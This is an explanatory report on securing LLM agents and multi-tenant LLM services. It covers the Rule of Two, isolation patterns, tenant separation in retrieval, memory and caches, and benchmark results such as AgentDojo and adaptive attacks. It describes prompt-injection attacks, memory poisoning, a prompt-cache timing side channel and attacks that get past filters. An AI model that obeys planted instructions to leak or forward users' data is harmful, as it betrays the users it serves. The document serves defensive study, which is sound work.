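*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) explains that data theft of this kind requires three things: untrusted content that carries the attacker's instruction, access to the private data being targeted, and a way to send that data out. If any one is missing, the theft fails. For example, an assistant that reads strangers' emails and customers' records but can't send anything out may follow a malicious instruction in an email, but it can't leak the records.

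Users can easily create this combination by accident. Willison worries most about those who connect tools from different suppliers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking tools to models. Each supplier can secure its own tool, but none controls what the user combines it with. Even a single email tool that can read and send meets all three conditions, because the inbox is private, strangers can write to it, and the tool can send messages anywhere. His example is a friendly email that asks the assistant to forward the user's password-reset messages and then delete them.

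The trifecta covers only data theft, as Willison acknowledges. If an attacker's email gets the shop's assistant to pay a false refund, the shop loses money even though no private data leaks.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) widens the third condition to include such actions. It defines three properties of an agent:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
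- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

Until someone finds a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these three within one session (one continuous context). If a task needs all three, a person or some other dependable check has to approve what the agent does.

Meta illustrates the rule with Email-Bot, an imaginary assistant that reads a user's inbox and sends replies. A spam email contains instructions to collect private messages and forward them to the attacker. As first described, the bot has all three properties and the attack works. There are three ways to remove one of these properties.

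In the BC configuration, Email-Bot can still read the inbox and send mail, but it processes messages only from trusted senders such as close friends, so the spam never reaches the model. This protection is only as good as the filter, which checks who sent a message but not who wrote it. If a friend forwards a newsletter, the model reads a stranger's text, and mail from a thief who has taken over the friend's account also passes the filter.

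The AC configuration lets Email-Bot read anything and send anything but gives it no access to sensitive data or systems, for example by running it in a test environment. The injection succeeds, but the attacker gets nothing of value. This is the most secure of the three configurations but the least useful, since most people want an email assistant for their real email.

That leaves AB, in which Email-Bot reads all the mail, including spam, but can send only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. Most users would probably choose this option, but it still has weaknesses. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that an injected message could ask a trusted colleague to approve a security-sensitive request or ignore an alert. They also warn that a draft can carry private data in invisible characters that even a careful reviewer would miss.

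An agent can change configuration mid-session if the change blocks the attack. In Meta's example, the agent starts in AC, browsing the web without access to private data, then loses the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. It cannot switch back, because anything hostile it read on the web is still in its context.

Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, liked the rule but objected to its diagram, which labelled every pair of properties "safe". He argued that an agent with A and C can do harm even without access to private data, because a stranger's text can make it change something. An exception for that pair would fix this but complicate the rule. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B includes any sensitive system, whether or not it holds private data, so an agent without B can write and communicate freely, but only where nothing important depends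 on it. Meta then changed the label from "safe" to "lower risk".

Ayzenberg's reply makes the rule consistent, but B then covers almost any tool worth giving to an agent, since a system where nothing important can change is usually a sandbox. Suppose the shop's assistant reads reviews and posts public replies under the shop's name. It sees no private data, but a hostile review could make it publish an insult or a false recall notice. By Ayzenberg's reading, the shop's public page is therefore a sensitive system, and the assistant has all three properties. Willison's objection still matters in practice, because a developer who ticks B only for private data will approve designs that the rule was meant to exclude.

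An agent's memory is another difficulty for the rule. A security blogger asked, in notes also titled *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), whether "change state" covers the agent's own stored notes, and thought the answer would be crucial for agents that keep them. If it doesn't, an agent could read a hostile page in one session and save a note, then load that note in a later session that has B and C but reads nothing from outside. Each session would obey the rule, but the attack would still work, much as it did in Greshake's mock assistant. The fix is to store each note with a record of whose text was in the context when the agent wrote it.

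A team of agents can break the rule in the same way. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) gives a version of the rule for teams. A team breaks it if untrusted text and private data can both reach the same agent, directly or through messages from other agents, and that agent can change state. In the paper's example of a payments team, the agent that makes payments might never open a stranger's message, but the stranger's words still reach it if another agent passes on what the message said. In the repaired team, ordinary code extracts a few fields from each message, and no model reads anything else the sender wrote.

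### Separating the reader from the actor

The repaired team follows a general principle of letting one component plan and act while a second component, which can't act, reads hostile text. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six designs that limit how untrusted text can influence an agent's actions.

| Pattern | What the design does | What hostile text can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Which listed action runs, if the text is in the request itself |
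| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any outside data | The contents of those calls, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and gives a restricted answer | The answer for that one document |
| Dual LLM | A model with tools never sees the text, and a model without tools reads it | The value that the reader returns |
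| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program first, and the program then handles the data | The data that passes through the program |
| Context-minimisation | The application deletes the user's message before the model writes its reply | The query that the model derived from the message |

The dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, shows the separation most clearly. Suppose a customer uploads a letter containing a new email address, and the shop wants to confirm that the letter has arrived. The planning model, which has the tools, uses a second model to extract the address from the letter, and ordinary code stores the address under a label such as $VAR$. The planner requests an email to $VAR$, and the code fills in the address as it sends the message. The planner receives only the label, so instructions in the letter cannot reach it.

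The letter can still supply the wrong address, so the code should check the recipient before it sends anything private. Code-then-execute, the basis of the research system CaMeL, extends the idea by having the planner write the whole task as a program.

The barrier is strongest when the reader can return very little. *L3M* (2026) gives the example of an agent that sorts bug reports from the public. A sealed program passes each report to a fresh model with no files and no network access, asks whether the report describes a fault in a particular component, and accepts only "yes", "no" or "unclear", converting any other reply to "unclear". Even if a hostile report takes over the reader completely, the attacker controls only which of the three words the main agent receives, or about 1.6 bits of information. *Twin Agent* allows short hints of bounded size through, which should help with harder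 tasks but gives an attacker more room to influence the main agent.

A useful test of these designs is whether an injection achieves more than an ordinary lie would. In the invoice search that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe, a separate model reads each file and reports only whether it is an invoice. An attacker can write a file that is wrongly counted as an invoice, but could do the same by sending a fake invoice. At the shop, a customer can use an injection to make a reader that returns only "damaged", "late" or "wrong item" report damage that never happened, but the customer could also get a human member of staff to report it by lying, and the shop already has ways to deal with that.

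This design is less flexible because the planner's questions have to be set before anyone has read the document, which rules out requests such as "do whatever this email needs". Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they depend on the current kind of language model, and they recommend building agents for particular applications. This advice suits a support assistant better than a personal assistant, since most support requests fall into a few types that the developer can list.

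### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes Lockdown Mode, which limits ChatGPT's outgoing requests. OpenAI launched it in February 2026 for enterprise and similar plans, with executives and security teams in mind. When the mode is on, ChatGPT can open only stored copies of web pages, so browsing sends no live requests outside OpenAI's network that an attacker's server could receive. The mode also turns off Agent Mode and Deep Research, which carries out long web investigations, and stops ChatGPT from downloading files. Fixed rules impose these limits, so a hijacked model can't override them.

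In Meta's terms, the user keeps A and B and gives up most of C. Willison approved of this, and inferred that ChatGPT's default settings do not robustly protect against a determined attacker. OpenAI says most users don't need the extra protection. They can both be right if few people are worth a determined attack, but cheaper attacks would make more people worth targeting.

OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode* describes gaps in the feature's protection. Injections can still cause wrong answers, and connected apps stay on in company-managed workspaces unless an administrator disables them. OpenAI advises administrators to allow an app to write only if they are sure that no attacker could see the result. This is a good test for any outbound tool, because even a change to a shared document can expose data to anyone who can open it.

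Lockdown Mode doesn't affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It also leaves ChatGPT's memory unchanged, and users can turn the mode off for a single chat, so an injected instruction saved to memory could take effect later in a chat without the restrictions. In November 2026, TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reported that the security firm Check Point had found a way around the restrictions, which OpenAI has since closed.

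## Why serving several tenants needs isolation outside the model

The software firm in the earlier example runs one deployment of the support assistant for two hundred shops. Each shop uploads its price lists, refund rules and staff notes, and its employees can ask the assistant about them. An employee of one shop, Alder, asks how large a refund Alder gives on wholesale orders. The search returns a document that closely matches the question but belongs to Birch, a competitor, and the model summarises it accurately.

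The mistake happened when the code put Birch's document into Alder's context. Nobody attacked the system. The document contained no hidden instructions, the model misused no tool, and its answer was faithful to the text, so even a perfect defence against prompt injection would have made no difference. The login correctly identified the user, but that didn't prevent the mistake either. *Tenant isolation*, from Amazon's cloud-computing business AWS, warns that in shared software generally, authenticating a user doesn't isolate tenants, which takes a separate mechanism.

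### Relevance and permission

Retrieval usually represents each text as a list of numbers, so that texts on similar subjects have similar lists, and ranks documents by how close their lists are to the question's. Keyword search scores documents by the words they share with the question. Either way, the score depends only on the question and the document, so it is the same no matter who asks.

Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, call this the relevance-authorization gap. For a question q from a user u, they require a search of the collection D to return only

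{d in D : relevance(q, d) > θ and P(u, d) = permit},

where θ is the lowest acceptable score and P is the access policy. A document has to pass both tests, and a high score on the first can't make up for failing the second.

Suppose θ is 0.70 and the assistant puts the three best documents into the context. The scores for the question about wholesale refunds might be:

| Document | Owner | Score |
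|---|---|---|
| Wholesale refund limits | Birch | 0.93 |
| Refunds on trade orders | Cedar | 0.90 |
| Trade customer refunds | Alder | 0.86 |
| Credit notes for trade accounts | Alder | 0.79 |
| Courier's guide to damage claims | Common to all shops | 0.74 |
| Christmas opening hours | Alder | 0.31 |

Without a permission check, two of the three documents in Alder's context belong to competitors. A stricter threshold of θ = 0.88 makes this worse, because only the competitors' documents pass. Shops in the same trade write about the same things in similar words, so no value of θ separates their documents.

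If the database checks permissions before ranking, it ranks only Alder's documents and the common one, and returns those with scores of 0.86, 0.79 and 0.74. If the code checks permissions afterwards, the search has already chosen documents from Birch, Cedar and Alder, and the code discards two of the three. Nothing leaks, but the rule about credit notes never reaches the assistant, which may answer wrongly.

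Fetching extra candidates helps only when there are few tenants. If two hundred shops have equally many documents that match equally well, a search that fetches fifteen candidates will find none of Alder's documents about 93% of the time (0.995¹⁵). It would have to fetch about six hundred to find three of them on average. This estimate is pessimistic, since some questions will match Alder's documents best, but Arceo and Narsing also saw results disappear as their test collection grew. They recommend databases that can filter during the search, and they still check the results afterwards in case the filter misses something.

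Either order keeps the data safe if the check comes before the code assembles the context. *Authorization Before Context* (Liu, 2026) explains that filtering the model's answer is too late because the model has already read the forbidden text. The model could also use that text without repeating any recognisable part of it.

### Taking identity from the session

The permission check also needs the right value for u. Suppose the search tool has the form search(query, tenant) and the model fills in both arguments. An Alder employee types that they have just moved to Birch and asks for the wholesale price list. The model sets the tenant to Birch, and the filter works as designed, returning Birch's price list.

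The tenant's ID should therefore come from the login session, as the customer's identity did in fetch_messages(). When the employee logs in, an identity service issues a signed token that includes this ID. AWS's *Introducing and applying tenant context* describes passing the token through the system with each request. The search service checks the signature and builds its filter from the token. The tool offered to the model takes only a query. If the employee or the model altered the token, the signature would no longer be valid.

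The server has to do this checking. Arceo and Narsing point out that if a program on the user's computer runs the agent's loop, a modified copy can skip the filter or call an unfiltered search. They found that running the loop on the server was slower, and they consider the client-side version reasonable when all tenants trust each other.

Jobs that run without a login session, such as one that summarises each shop's complaints overnight, have to take the tenant from the record they are processing. If the record doesn't name a tenant, the job has to stop with an error, because a query with an empty filter may return every tenant's documents. The labels on the documents also have to be correct, because if someone uploads Birch's price list under Alder's name, it will pass every later check.

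### Why an instruction in the system prompt is no boundary

If a developer instead lets the search return any customer's data and adds "do not reveal other customers' data" to the system prompt, the model has to filter the data after it is already in the context. The passages may not show whose data they contain, because a paragraph about wholesale refunds often doesn't mention whose refunds they are. Labelling each passage with its owner would help, but the code that adds the labels could just as easily leave out other customers' passages.

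Models also make mistakes when they have the information they need. *PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) presents 265 workplace scenarios in which an agent knows facts about several colleagues but should use only some of them. To schedule a meeting, for example, the agent needs to know that someone is busy from ten to eleven, but it should leave out that they have a medical appointment. Even with a strong privacy instruction, all eight models passed on facts they should have withheld when they had access to everything. GPT-6 Astra passed on 19% of the facts it should have withheld and Claude Fable 5.1 passed on 40%, counting a fact if it appeared in any of three runs.

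These scenarios involve colleagues, and working out what a task needs is probably harder than keeping two companies apart, so the rates between tenants could be much lower. However, the rate depended heavily on the kind of fact. GPT-5.6 Sol passed on 0.2% of personal details unrelated to the task, but 43% of facts that seemed relevant to the decision and weren't. A search with no permission filter returns this second kind of fact from other tenants' documents, because it selects documents that look relevant.

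If the search put another shop's document into the context 10,000 times a day, even a 0.1% disclosure rate would mean ten disclosures a day. An attacker could also recover a fact through a series of yes-or-no answers, as in Brauchler's joke-rating service. The instruction is easy to include, but the threat model should not count it as a protection.

### What tenants share

The document index is only one of the places where tenants' data can mix. AWS's *Enforcing tenant isolation* advises developers to find every point where a request can reach a resource and ask whether it crosses a tenant boundary. In an LLM application, the main ones are:

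| Shared place | How data can cross | What keeps tenants apart |
|---|---|---|
| Document index | Another tenant's document ranks first | A permission filter in the search |
| Conversation history and memory | The application loads text from another tenant's session | An owner on every item, including summaries |
| Cached answers | A similar question gets another tenant's answer | The tenant's ID in the cache key |
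| Prompt cache | A fast response shows that someone sent the same opening text | A separate cache for each tenant |
| Logs | Staff or dashboards search all tenants' prompts together | An owner and access rules for each entry |
| Fine-tuned weights | The model repeats another tenant's training data | A separate tuned model, or no tenant data in training |
| Tool credentials | One key opens every tenant's records | A key limited to the current tenant |
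| Code sandbox | A script finds files from an earlier session | A new sandbox for each session |

**Conversation history** can leak data between tenants when one person works for both. Suppose a bookkeeper for Alder and Birch switches accounts without closing the chat. New searches return only Birch's documents, but Alder's sales figures are still in the context and may end up in a report the assistant drafts for Birch. The application should start an empty context whenever the tenant changes.

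**Memory** is harder to divide, because agents rewrite what they store. *Entity-Collision* (2026) describes a bug in which a user called Alice told an agent that she was meeting Mallory at three. A background step condensed this and saved it without an owner. The system treated memories without an owner as system-wide, so Alice's meeting was no longer private. The developers found the bug before any outside user was exposed, and fixed it with a one-line change that copied the owner from the original note.

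A summary of notes from several owners can't inherit a single owner from those notes. Liu's system, a personal agent that talks to its owner's contacts, shows such summaries only to its owner. This withholds some useful material from the contacts, but the system can't check the summary fact by fact.

The check also has to cover every way of reading the memory. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) tested a live memory service that divided one tenant's agents into groups. Searches only partly enforced the group boundaries, and an agent with a record's ID could fetch that record from a group it had no right to read. The service had the requesting agent's identity but didn't use it when fetching by ID. Liu's system gives the same "not found" reply for missing and forbidden records, so a caller can't learn that a forbidden record exists.

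Shared memory can also change another user's answers without revealing anything. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hospital user who explains that by "last year" they mean the past twelve months. The agent remembers this, applies it to a colleague who means the calendar year, and gives the colleague a wrong patient count. In tests on GPT-4o, an older model, harmless notes like this changed the outcome in 57–71% of runs. Yang and colleagues chose notes and tasks that were likely to clash, so ordinary use should produce fewer errors. If tenants shared memory, Birch's habits could alter Alder's figures in the same way, and Alder would have little chance of finding out why.

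**Cached answers** can leak between tenants without the model running. *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (Song, Pang and colleagues, 2024) describes the semantic cache, which saves money by storing answers and reusing them for questions with a similar meaning. It treats "recommend a comedy movie" and "give me suggestions for a comedy movie" as the same request. If Birch asks how many orders it shipped last week and Alder then asks almost the same thing, a shared cache returns Birch's number to Alder. If the cache key includes the tenant's ID, Alder's question can match only Alder's earlier questions.

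Logs need the same permissions as the data they record. Even if a search excludes Birch's documents from Alder's context, a "recent questions" page may show Alder everything Birch typed. Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues (2025), in *Systematization of Knowledge*, warn that tools with too much access can bring private data into the logs as well as the context.

**Fine-tuned weights** are the only place on the list where no filter works. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller set of examples, which adjusts numbers throughout the model. Nobody can tell which tenant a number came from, so the code can't leave out Birch's part when Alder asks a question. Microsoft's *Architectural approaches for AI and ML in multitenant solutions* advises treating a model as about as sensitive as the data that trained it. It also advises developers to consider whether they could exclude a tenant who objects.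 This is easy with a document index, but with a shared model it may require retraining. If the assistant only needs facts, retrieval is usually simpler.

**Tool credentials** can leak through memory as well as through broad permissions. *Whose Credential Is It?* (2026) is about how an agent's memory attributes items to their owners, and how that affects the misuse of other users' accounts. If an agent saves login details in a memory shared across users, a search may return another user's credential, and the agent could then accidentally act on the wrong account. Giving each user a separate store would prevent this, as would keeping credentials out of memory and having the tool's code fetch them for the current session.

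**Code sandboxes** limit what a script can reach outside them, but a reused sandbox may still contain the last user's files. If Birch's script saves a sales spreadsheet in a temporary folder, Alder's script can open it an hour later in the same sandbox. AWS's *Building multi-tenant agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) recommends a small virtual machine for each session, which avoids much of the overhead of a full one.

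### How response times reveal another user's text

The prompt cache leaks differently, because the attacker never receives any of the victim's text. Before writing its first token, a model processes the whole prompt and computes sets of numbers, called keys and values, for each token. These depend only on that token and the ones before it, so two prompts that begin with the same thousand tokens have identical keys and values for those tokens. The serving engine stores them after the first prompt and reuses them for the second.

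Roughly, the time to the first token is

T = T₀ + c(n − m),

where n is the number of tokens in the prompt, m is the number that match the cache from the beginning, c is the processing time per token, and T₀ covers everything else. The user chooses the prompt and can measure T, so they can estimate m.

Suppose Alder has a copy of a supplier's standard contract and wants to know whether a competitor is negotiating with that supplier. The assistant's prompt begins with the same 1,000 tokens of instructions for every shop, followed by whatever the user pastes in. Let T₀ be 50 milliseconds and c be 0.1 milliseconds.

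1. Birch pastes in the contract, which is 6,000 tokens long, and asks a question about it. The engine processes the prompt and keeps the results.
2. Alder pastes in the same contract and adds a different question of 20 tokens.
3. The engine compares Alder's prompt with the cache from the first token onwards. It finds the instructions and the contract, and has to process only the question.
4. Alder sees the first word after about 52 milliseconds. If nobody had sent the contract, the engine would have had to process 6,020 tokens, and the wait would have been about 650 milliseconds.

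Alder learns that someone sent this text recently, but not who. If only two shops might want that supplier, this could be enough.

An attacker has to work harder to discover text they don't already have. *CacheSolidarity* (Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for an email to their manager, John Doe, about delaying "Project Phoenix". An attacker can try likely names, keep whichever gives a faster response, and extend the guess from there. Each step depends on a small difference in response time. The open-source engine vLLM stores its cache in blocks of 16 tokens, so one more matching block would save only 1.6 milliseconds with the numbers above. The attacker can't repeat a guess to average out the noise, because the first attempt puts the guess in the cache and the second will match it. Song and colleagues solved this by sending batches of unrelated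 requests to push the old entries out.

The match also has to start at the first token. If the prompt begins with the shop's name and account number, a message typed by someone at Alder comes after Alder's own details and can't match anything from Birch. An attacker with direct access to the same model service could still write the whole prompt, including a guess at Birch's details. Pennas and colleagues found the difference easier to see with long shared openings and large models, and nearly invisible on a busy server, where most of the wait is queueing.

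Model providers already limit who can share a cache. OpenAI separates organisations, Anthropic separates workspaces within an organisation, and Amazon Bedrock separates accounts. These limits protect the software firm from the provider's other customers, but all two hundred shops usually reach the model through the firm's single account. The firm therefore has to separate them itself, for example by giving each tenant its own workspace where the provider offers this. vLLM shares the cache among everyone by default, but the application can attach a value called cache_salt to each request so that only requests with the same value can match. The server should set this value from the session, because an attacker who could choose it could use Birch's value to match Birch's requests.

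With separate caches, the engine processes the common instructions once for each of two hundred shops, instead of once for all of them. Pennas and colleagues designed CacheSolidarity to keep more of the saving from sharing. It lets users share an opening until a second person reuses it, then prevents others from matching what the first person wrote next. An attacker can still succeed with a correct first guess if nobody else has reused the opening. That risk may be acceptable for holiday plans, but separate caches seem better for competitors' contracts.

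### Separate, shared and mixed infrastructure

The firm could avoid most of these problems by giving each shop its own copy of everything. AWS calls this the silo model. It calls shared infrastructure the pool model, and a mixture of the two the bridge model.

| Model | Main costs | What one coding mistake can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Silo | Infrastructure and maintenance for every tenant | Usually one tenant, if a request goes to the wrong copy |
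| Pool | Filters on every shared place, and busy tenants slowing down others | Potentially every tenant |
| Bridge | Two arrangements to build and maintain | The tenants in the shared part |

Suppose a separate database costs £100 a month and a large shared one costs £3,000. Two hundred separate databases would cost £20,000 a month. If the ten largest shops had their own databases and the rest shared one, the firm would pay about £4,000. Microsoft's *Design a secure multitenant RAG inferencing solution* (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means answering from retrieved documents) advises against separate stores when there are many small tenants, partly because a cloud service may limit how many stores a customer can have. It lists easier billing as one advantage of separate stores, because the whole cost of each store belongs to one tenant.

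The firm can isolate some components and share others. Arceo and Narsing share the model and protect the data that reaches it. If the firm uses three models, a full silo needs six hundred copies, while sharing needs three. An ordinary model retains nothing between requests except what the caches hold, so sharing it adds little risk as long as nobody has trained it on tenants' data. Separate document stores with a shared model would therefore give the firm much of the protection of a silo without its largest cost.

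Separate stores still depend on shared code to choose the right one. Microsoft recommends putting a single programming interface in front of all the stores. It takes the user's identity, selects the store, applies the filters and records what the user read. No other code may query the stores. The firm can then test one component thoroughly. If the filters were scattered through the application, a programmer adding a feature could forget one. A mistake in this component could affect every tenant, so it deserves more testing than the rest.

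### Permissions within one tenant

Keeping Birch's documents away from Alder doesn't mean that everyone at Alder should see all of Alder's documents. A warehouse worker may need the returns policy but shouldn't be able to ask about a colleague's salary. Microsoft gives the example of a healthcare service in which patients see their own records, clinicians see their patients' records, and an auditor sees all of them. The policy in the retrieval formula therefore has two parts:

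P(u, d) permits user u to read document d only if d belongs to u's tenant or is common to all tenants, and the rules of u's tenant also let u read d.

A separate store for Alder handles the first part, the boundary between tenants, but not the second, the rules for Alder's own staff. The software firm sets the boundary, which hardly ever needs an exception, while Alder sets the staff rules, which change whenever someone joins, leaves or gets promoted. If the firm copies those rules into the index when Alder uploads a document, the copy may be out of date by the time someone searches. Cached answers also need both parts, since a salary figure that the assistant gave to Alder's owner shouldn't come back when the warehouse worker asks a similar question.

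Group chats complicate this because several people read the same answer. Liu proposes labelling each remembered fact with its audience, the people present when the agent recorded it. The agent may use the fact only if everyone now in the conversation belongs to that audience. If Alder's owner tells the assistant about a planned redundancy in a private chat with the accountant, the assistant can't bring it up in a group that includes the warehouse worker. A fact from the group can still come up in the private chat. When the application can't tell who is in a conversation, it uses only public facts. The rule sometimes withholds too much, such as when two people separately told the assistant the same thing, but Liu prefers this to having software guess what people already know.

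## Experiments on agents that read hostile content

An agent that reads a stranger's email can follow an instruction hidden in it. Researchers measure how often this happens by building a mock office or bank, planting an instruction in one of its documents, and giving an agent an ordinary job that involves reading that document.

### How AgentDojo tests an agent

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a test of this kind that researchers still use. It simulates an office workspace, a Slack team chat, a travel agency and a bank. In each setting, the agent receives a user task, such as paying the bill in a certain file, and the attacker has an injection task, such as sending as much money as possible to their own account. The researchers plant an instruction for the injection task somewhere that an outsider could plausibly write to and that the agent has to read to complete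 the user task.

They pair every user task with every injection task from the same setting:

| Setting | User tasks | Injection tasks | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

After each run, ordinary code checks what has changed, for example whether money left the account. Debenedetti and colleagues didn't want a language model as the judge, because an instruction that takes over the agent might take over the judge as well. They report three rates:

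- Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks it.
- Utility under attack is the share of pairs in which the agent completes the user's task with no harmful side effects.
- The attack success rate is the share of pairs in which the attacker's goal is met.

An agent that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero, so this rate means little without the other two. An agent can also look secure because it is not competent enough to carry out the injected task. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that AgentDojo therefore also gives the agent each injection task as an ordinary user request, to see whether it can do the task at all.

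In 2024, attacks on OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded in 47.7% of pairs when the planted text addressed the model and the user by their correct names. Getting either name wrong cut the rate to about 23%. The rate reached 92% in the Slack setting, where the attacker controlled much of what the agent read. One travel attack never worked because it required the agent to book an expensive hotel and email out the user's personal details, and the agent often did only one. More capable models tended to be easier to attack, since weaker ones failed at the attacker's task even when they tried to do it. That pattern has not lasted, and the strongest models of 2026 resist attacks far better.

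An agent can do well on AgentDojo by ignoring every instruction it finds in a document. But real jobs often involve following such instructions, as when a programmer asks an agent to install something according to its setup guide. *StepGuard* (2026) therefore also uses a newer test, AgentDyn, which has longer tasks and includes helpful third-party instructions that the agent must follow to do what the user asked.

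### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Testing a defence against a fixed set of attacks shows only how it handles those attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defences against attackers who study the defence first. Ten of the defences were aimed mainly at prompt injection and two at jailbreaks. The original evaluations reported attack success rates near zero for most of them.

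The automated attacks work in a loop. A program proposes some wordings, scores how close each one comes to the attacker's goal, keeps the best and uses them to write the next batch. Against most of the twelve defences, the attacks eventually succeeded more than 90% of the time. The results for prompt injection include:

| Defence | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks off parts of the context with special tokens | Above 95% |
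| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Separate filters that look for injections | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Another such filter | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent a second time without the user's request and compares the tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

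With AgentDojo's standard attacks, the rate for spotlighting and prompt sandwiching had been as low as 1%, and MetaSecAlign's developers had reported 2%.

Many of the successful attacks presented the attacker's task as a step that the user's task required. Repeating the user's request does not stop these attacks, because the agent treats the attacker's task as part of that request. Some of the texts that got past filters read like ordinary office rules, and a filter strict enough to catch them would also block a lot of legitimate mail.

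Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 human attackers. Automated search succeeded in 69% of a selected set of scenarios, while at least one human attacker succeeded in each of them.

The automated attackers had plenty of computing power and could see a filter's confidence score when they attacked it, advantages that a stranger emailing the shop wouldn't have. Nasr and colleagues answer that security tests conventionally assume an attacker who knows the design, and that a defence was never strong if a day of rented computing can break it. The human attackers also had only limited information and feedback. Still, the percentages are a poor guide to how often real attacks succeed. They are good evidence that a defence that stops nearly all old attacks can fail once somebody targets it. Nasr and colleagues still recommend filters as one layer, since they stop unsophisticated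 attackers with few resources.

### Protection by architecture

Debenedetti and colleagues also tried a defence that limits the agent's tools. Before GPT-4o read any outside text, it had to choose the tools it would need for the user's task, and the software removed the rest. An agent asked to summarise emails, for example, could read them but not send them. With this defence, attacks succeeded in 7.5% of pairs.

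The remaining successes are roughly what one would expect, because in 17% of pairs the tools needed for the user's task were also enough for the attack. If the filter stopped every other attack, and these succeeded at GPT-4o's usual rate of 47.7%, the overall rate would be 0.17 × 0.477, or about 8%. The filter removes the tools an attack needs, but leaves the model as likely as before to follow planted instructions. It works less well when the agent can't plan its tools in advance. It may also fail in a long conversation, because an attacker can plant an instruction to wait until the user asks for something that needs the same tool as the attack.

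CaMeL, a 2025 research system, handles more of these cases. A planning model that sees only the user's request writes the whole task as a program. Ordinary code then runs the program, records where each value came from, and checks every tool call against a policy before allowing it.

Suppose the user asks the agent to pay a bill. As in the dual LLM pattern, an isolated model reads the file containing the bill and returns the account number and the amount. No text in the file can add a step to the program, so rephrasing an injected instruction doesn't help an attacker. The file can still supply a false account number, so the policy has to specify whether the agent may send money to an account number taken from an untrusted file. The cautious choice is to ask the user first.

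CaMeL's guarantee holds only if the policy is sound and the code enforces it correctly, and it doesn't cover false statements in a summary. CaMeL also completed fewer AgentDojo tasks than an unprotected agent, needed more computation, and requires someone to write the policies.

### Results for newer models

Model developers now publish injection results with most releases. The security firm Gray Swan attacked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, with very strong injections. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. Some rival models had rates as high as 92%.

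Later models resisted prompt injection better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that on a Gray Swan test allowing 15 attempts, the attack success rate fell from 5.5% against Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0% against Opus 5. As a browser agent in Anthropic's own software, Opus 5 resisted the attacks in all 129 test scenarios. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model on an external test of indirect injection. Fable 5.1, which anyone can use, is the same model with stricter safeguards. OpenAI likewise found GPT-6 Astra significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol.

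How well a model resists an attack can depend heavily on where the attack arrives. VentureBeat reports that in February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. The chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) ran 13 models from six providers on AgentDojo and found that security rankings do not hold when the route of attack changes. A developer whose agent reads screenshots should therefore look for results from attacks delivered through screenshots.

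### Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, traditionally asked the user to approve commands one at a time. In August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default on most plans. In this mode, a classifier reviews each tool call and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. Other checks scan web pages, files and tool results for planted instructions, and add a warning to the context if they find any. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

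Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the tests behind this decision. The company commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 indirect injection scenarios ten times each. A successful attack would have caused serious harm outside the test, such as stolen data or financial fraud.

| Agent and mode | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in auto mode | 0 of 720 attempts |
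| Anthropic's latest models with no extra safeguards | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, with automatic review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, with full access | 19.03% |

The zero in the first row is mostly evidence about the models, because at the 0.09% rate in the second row, auto mode had almost nothing left to stop. Two successes in 2,160 attempts, or 720 on each of three models, would give that rate. The rows for GPT-5.6 Sol are better evidence of the value of automatic review, which prevented about two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked.

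Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, which was not among the models it reported on. This made the comparison fairer, because every model faced attacks written for a different one. But nobody adapted the attacks to the tested models, the step that raised success rates so much for Nasr and colleagues. Anthropic also notes that the test left out the safeguards in each company's own browser extension, and that OpenAI had since released a new version of its automatic review.

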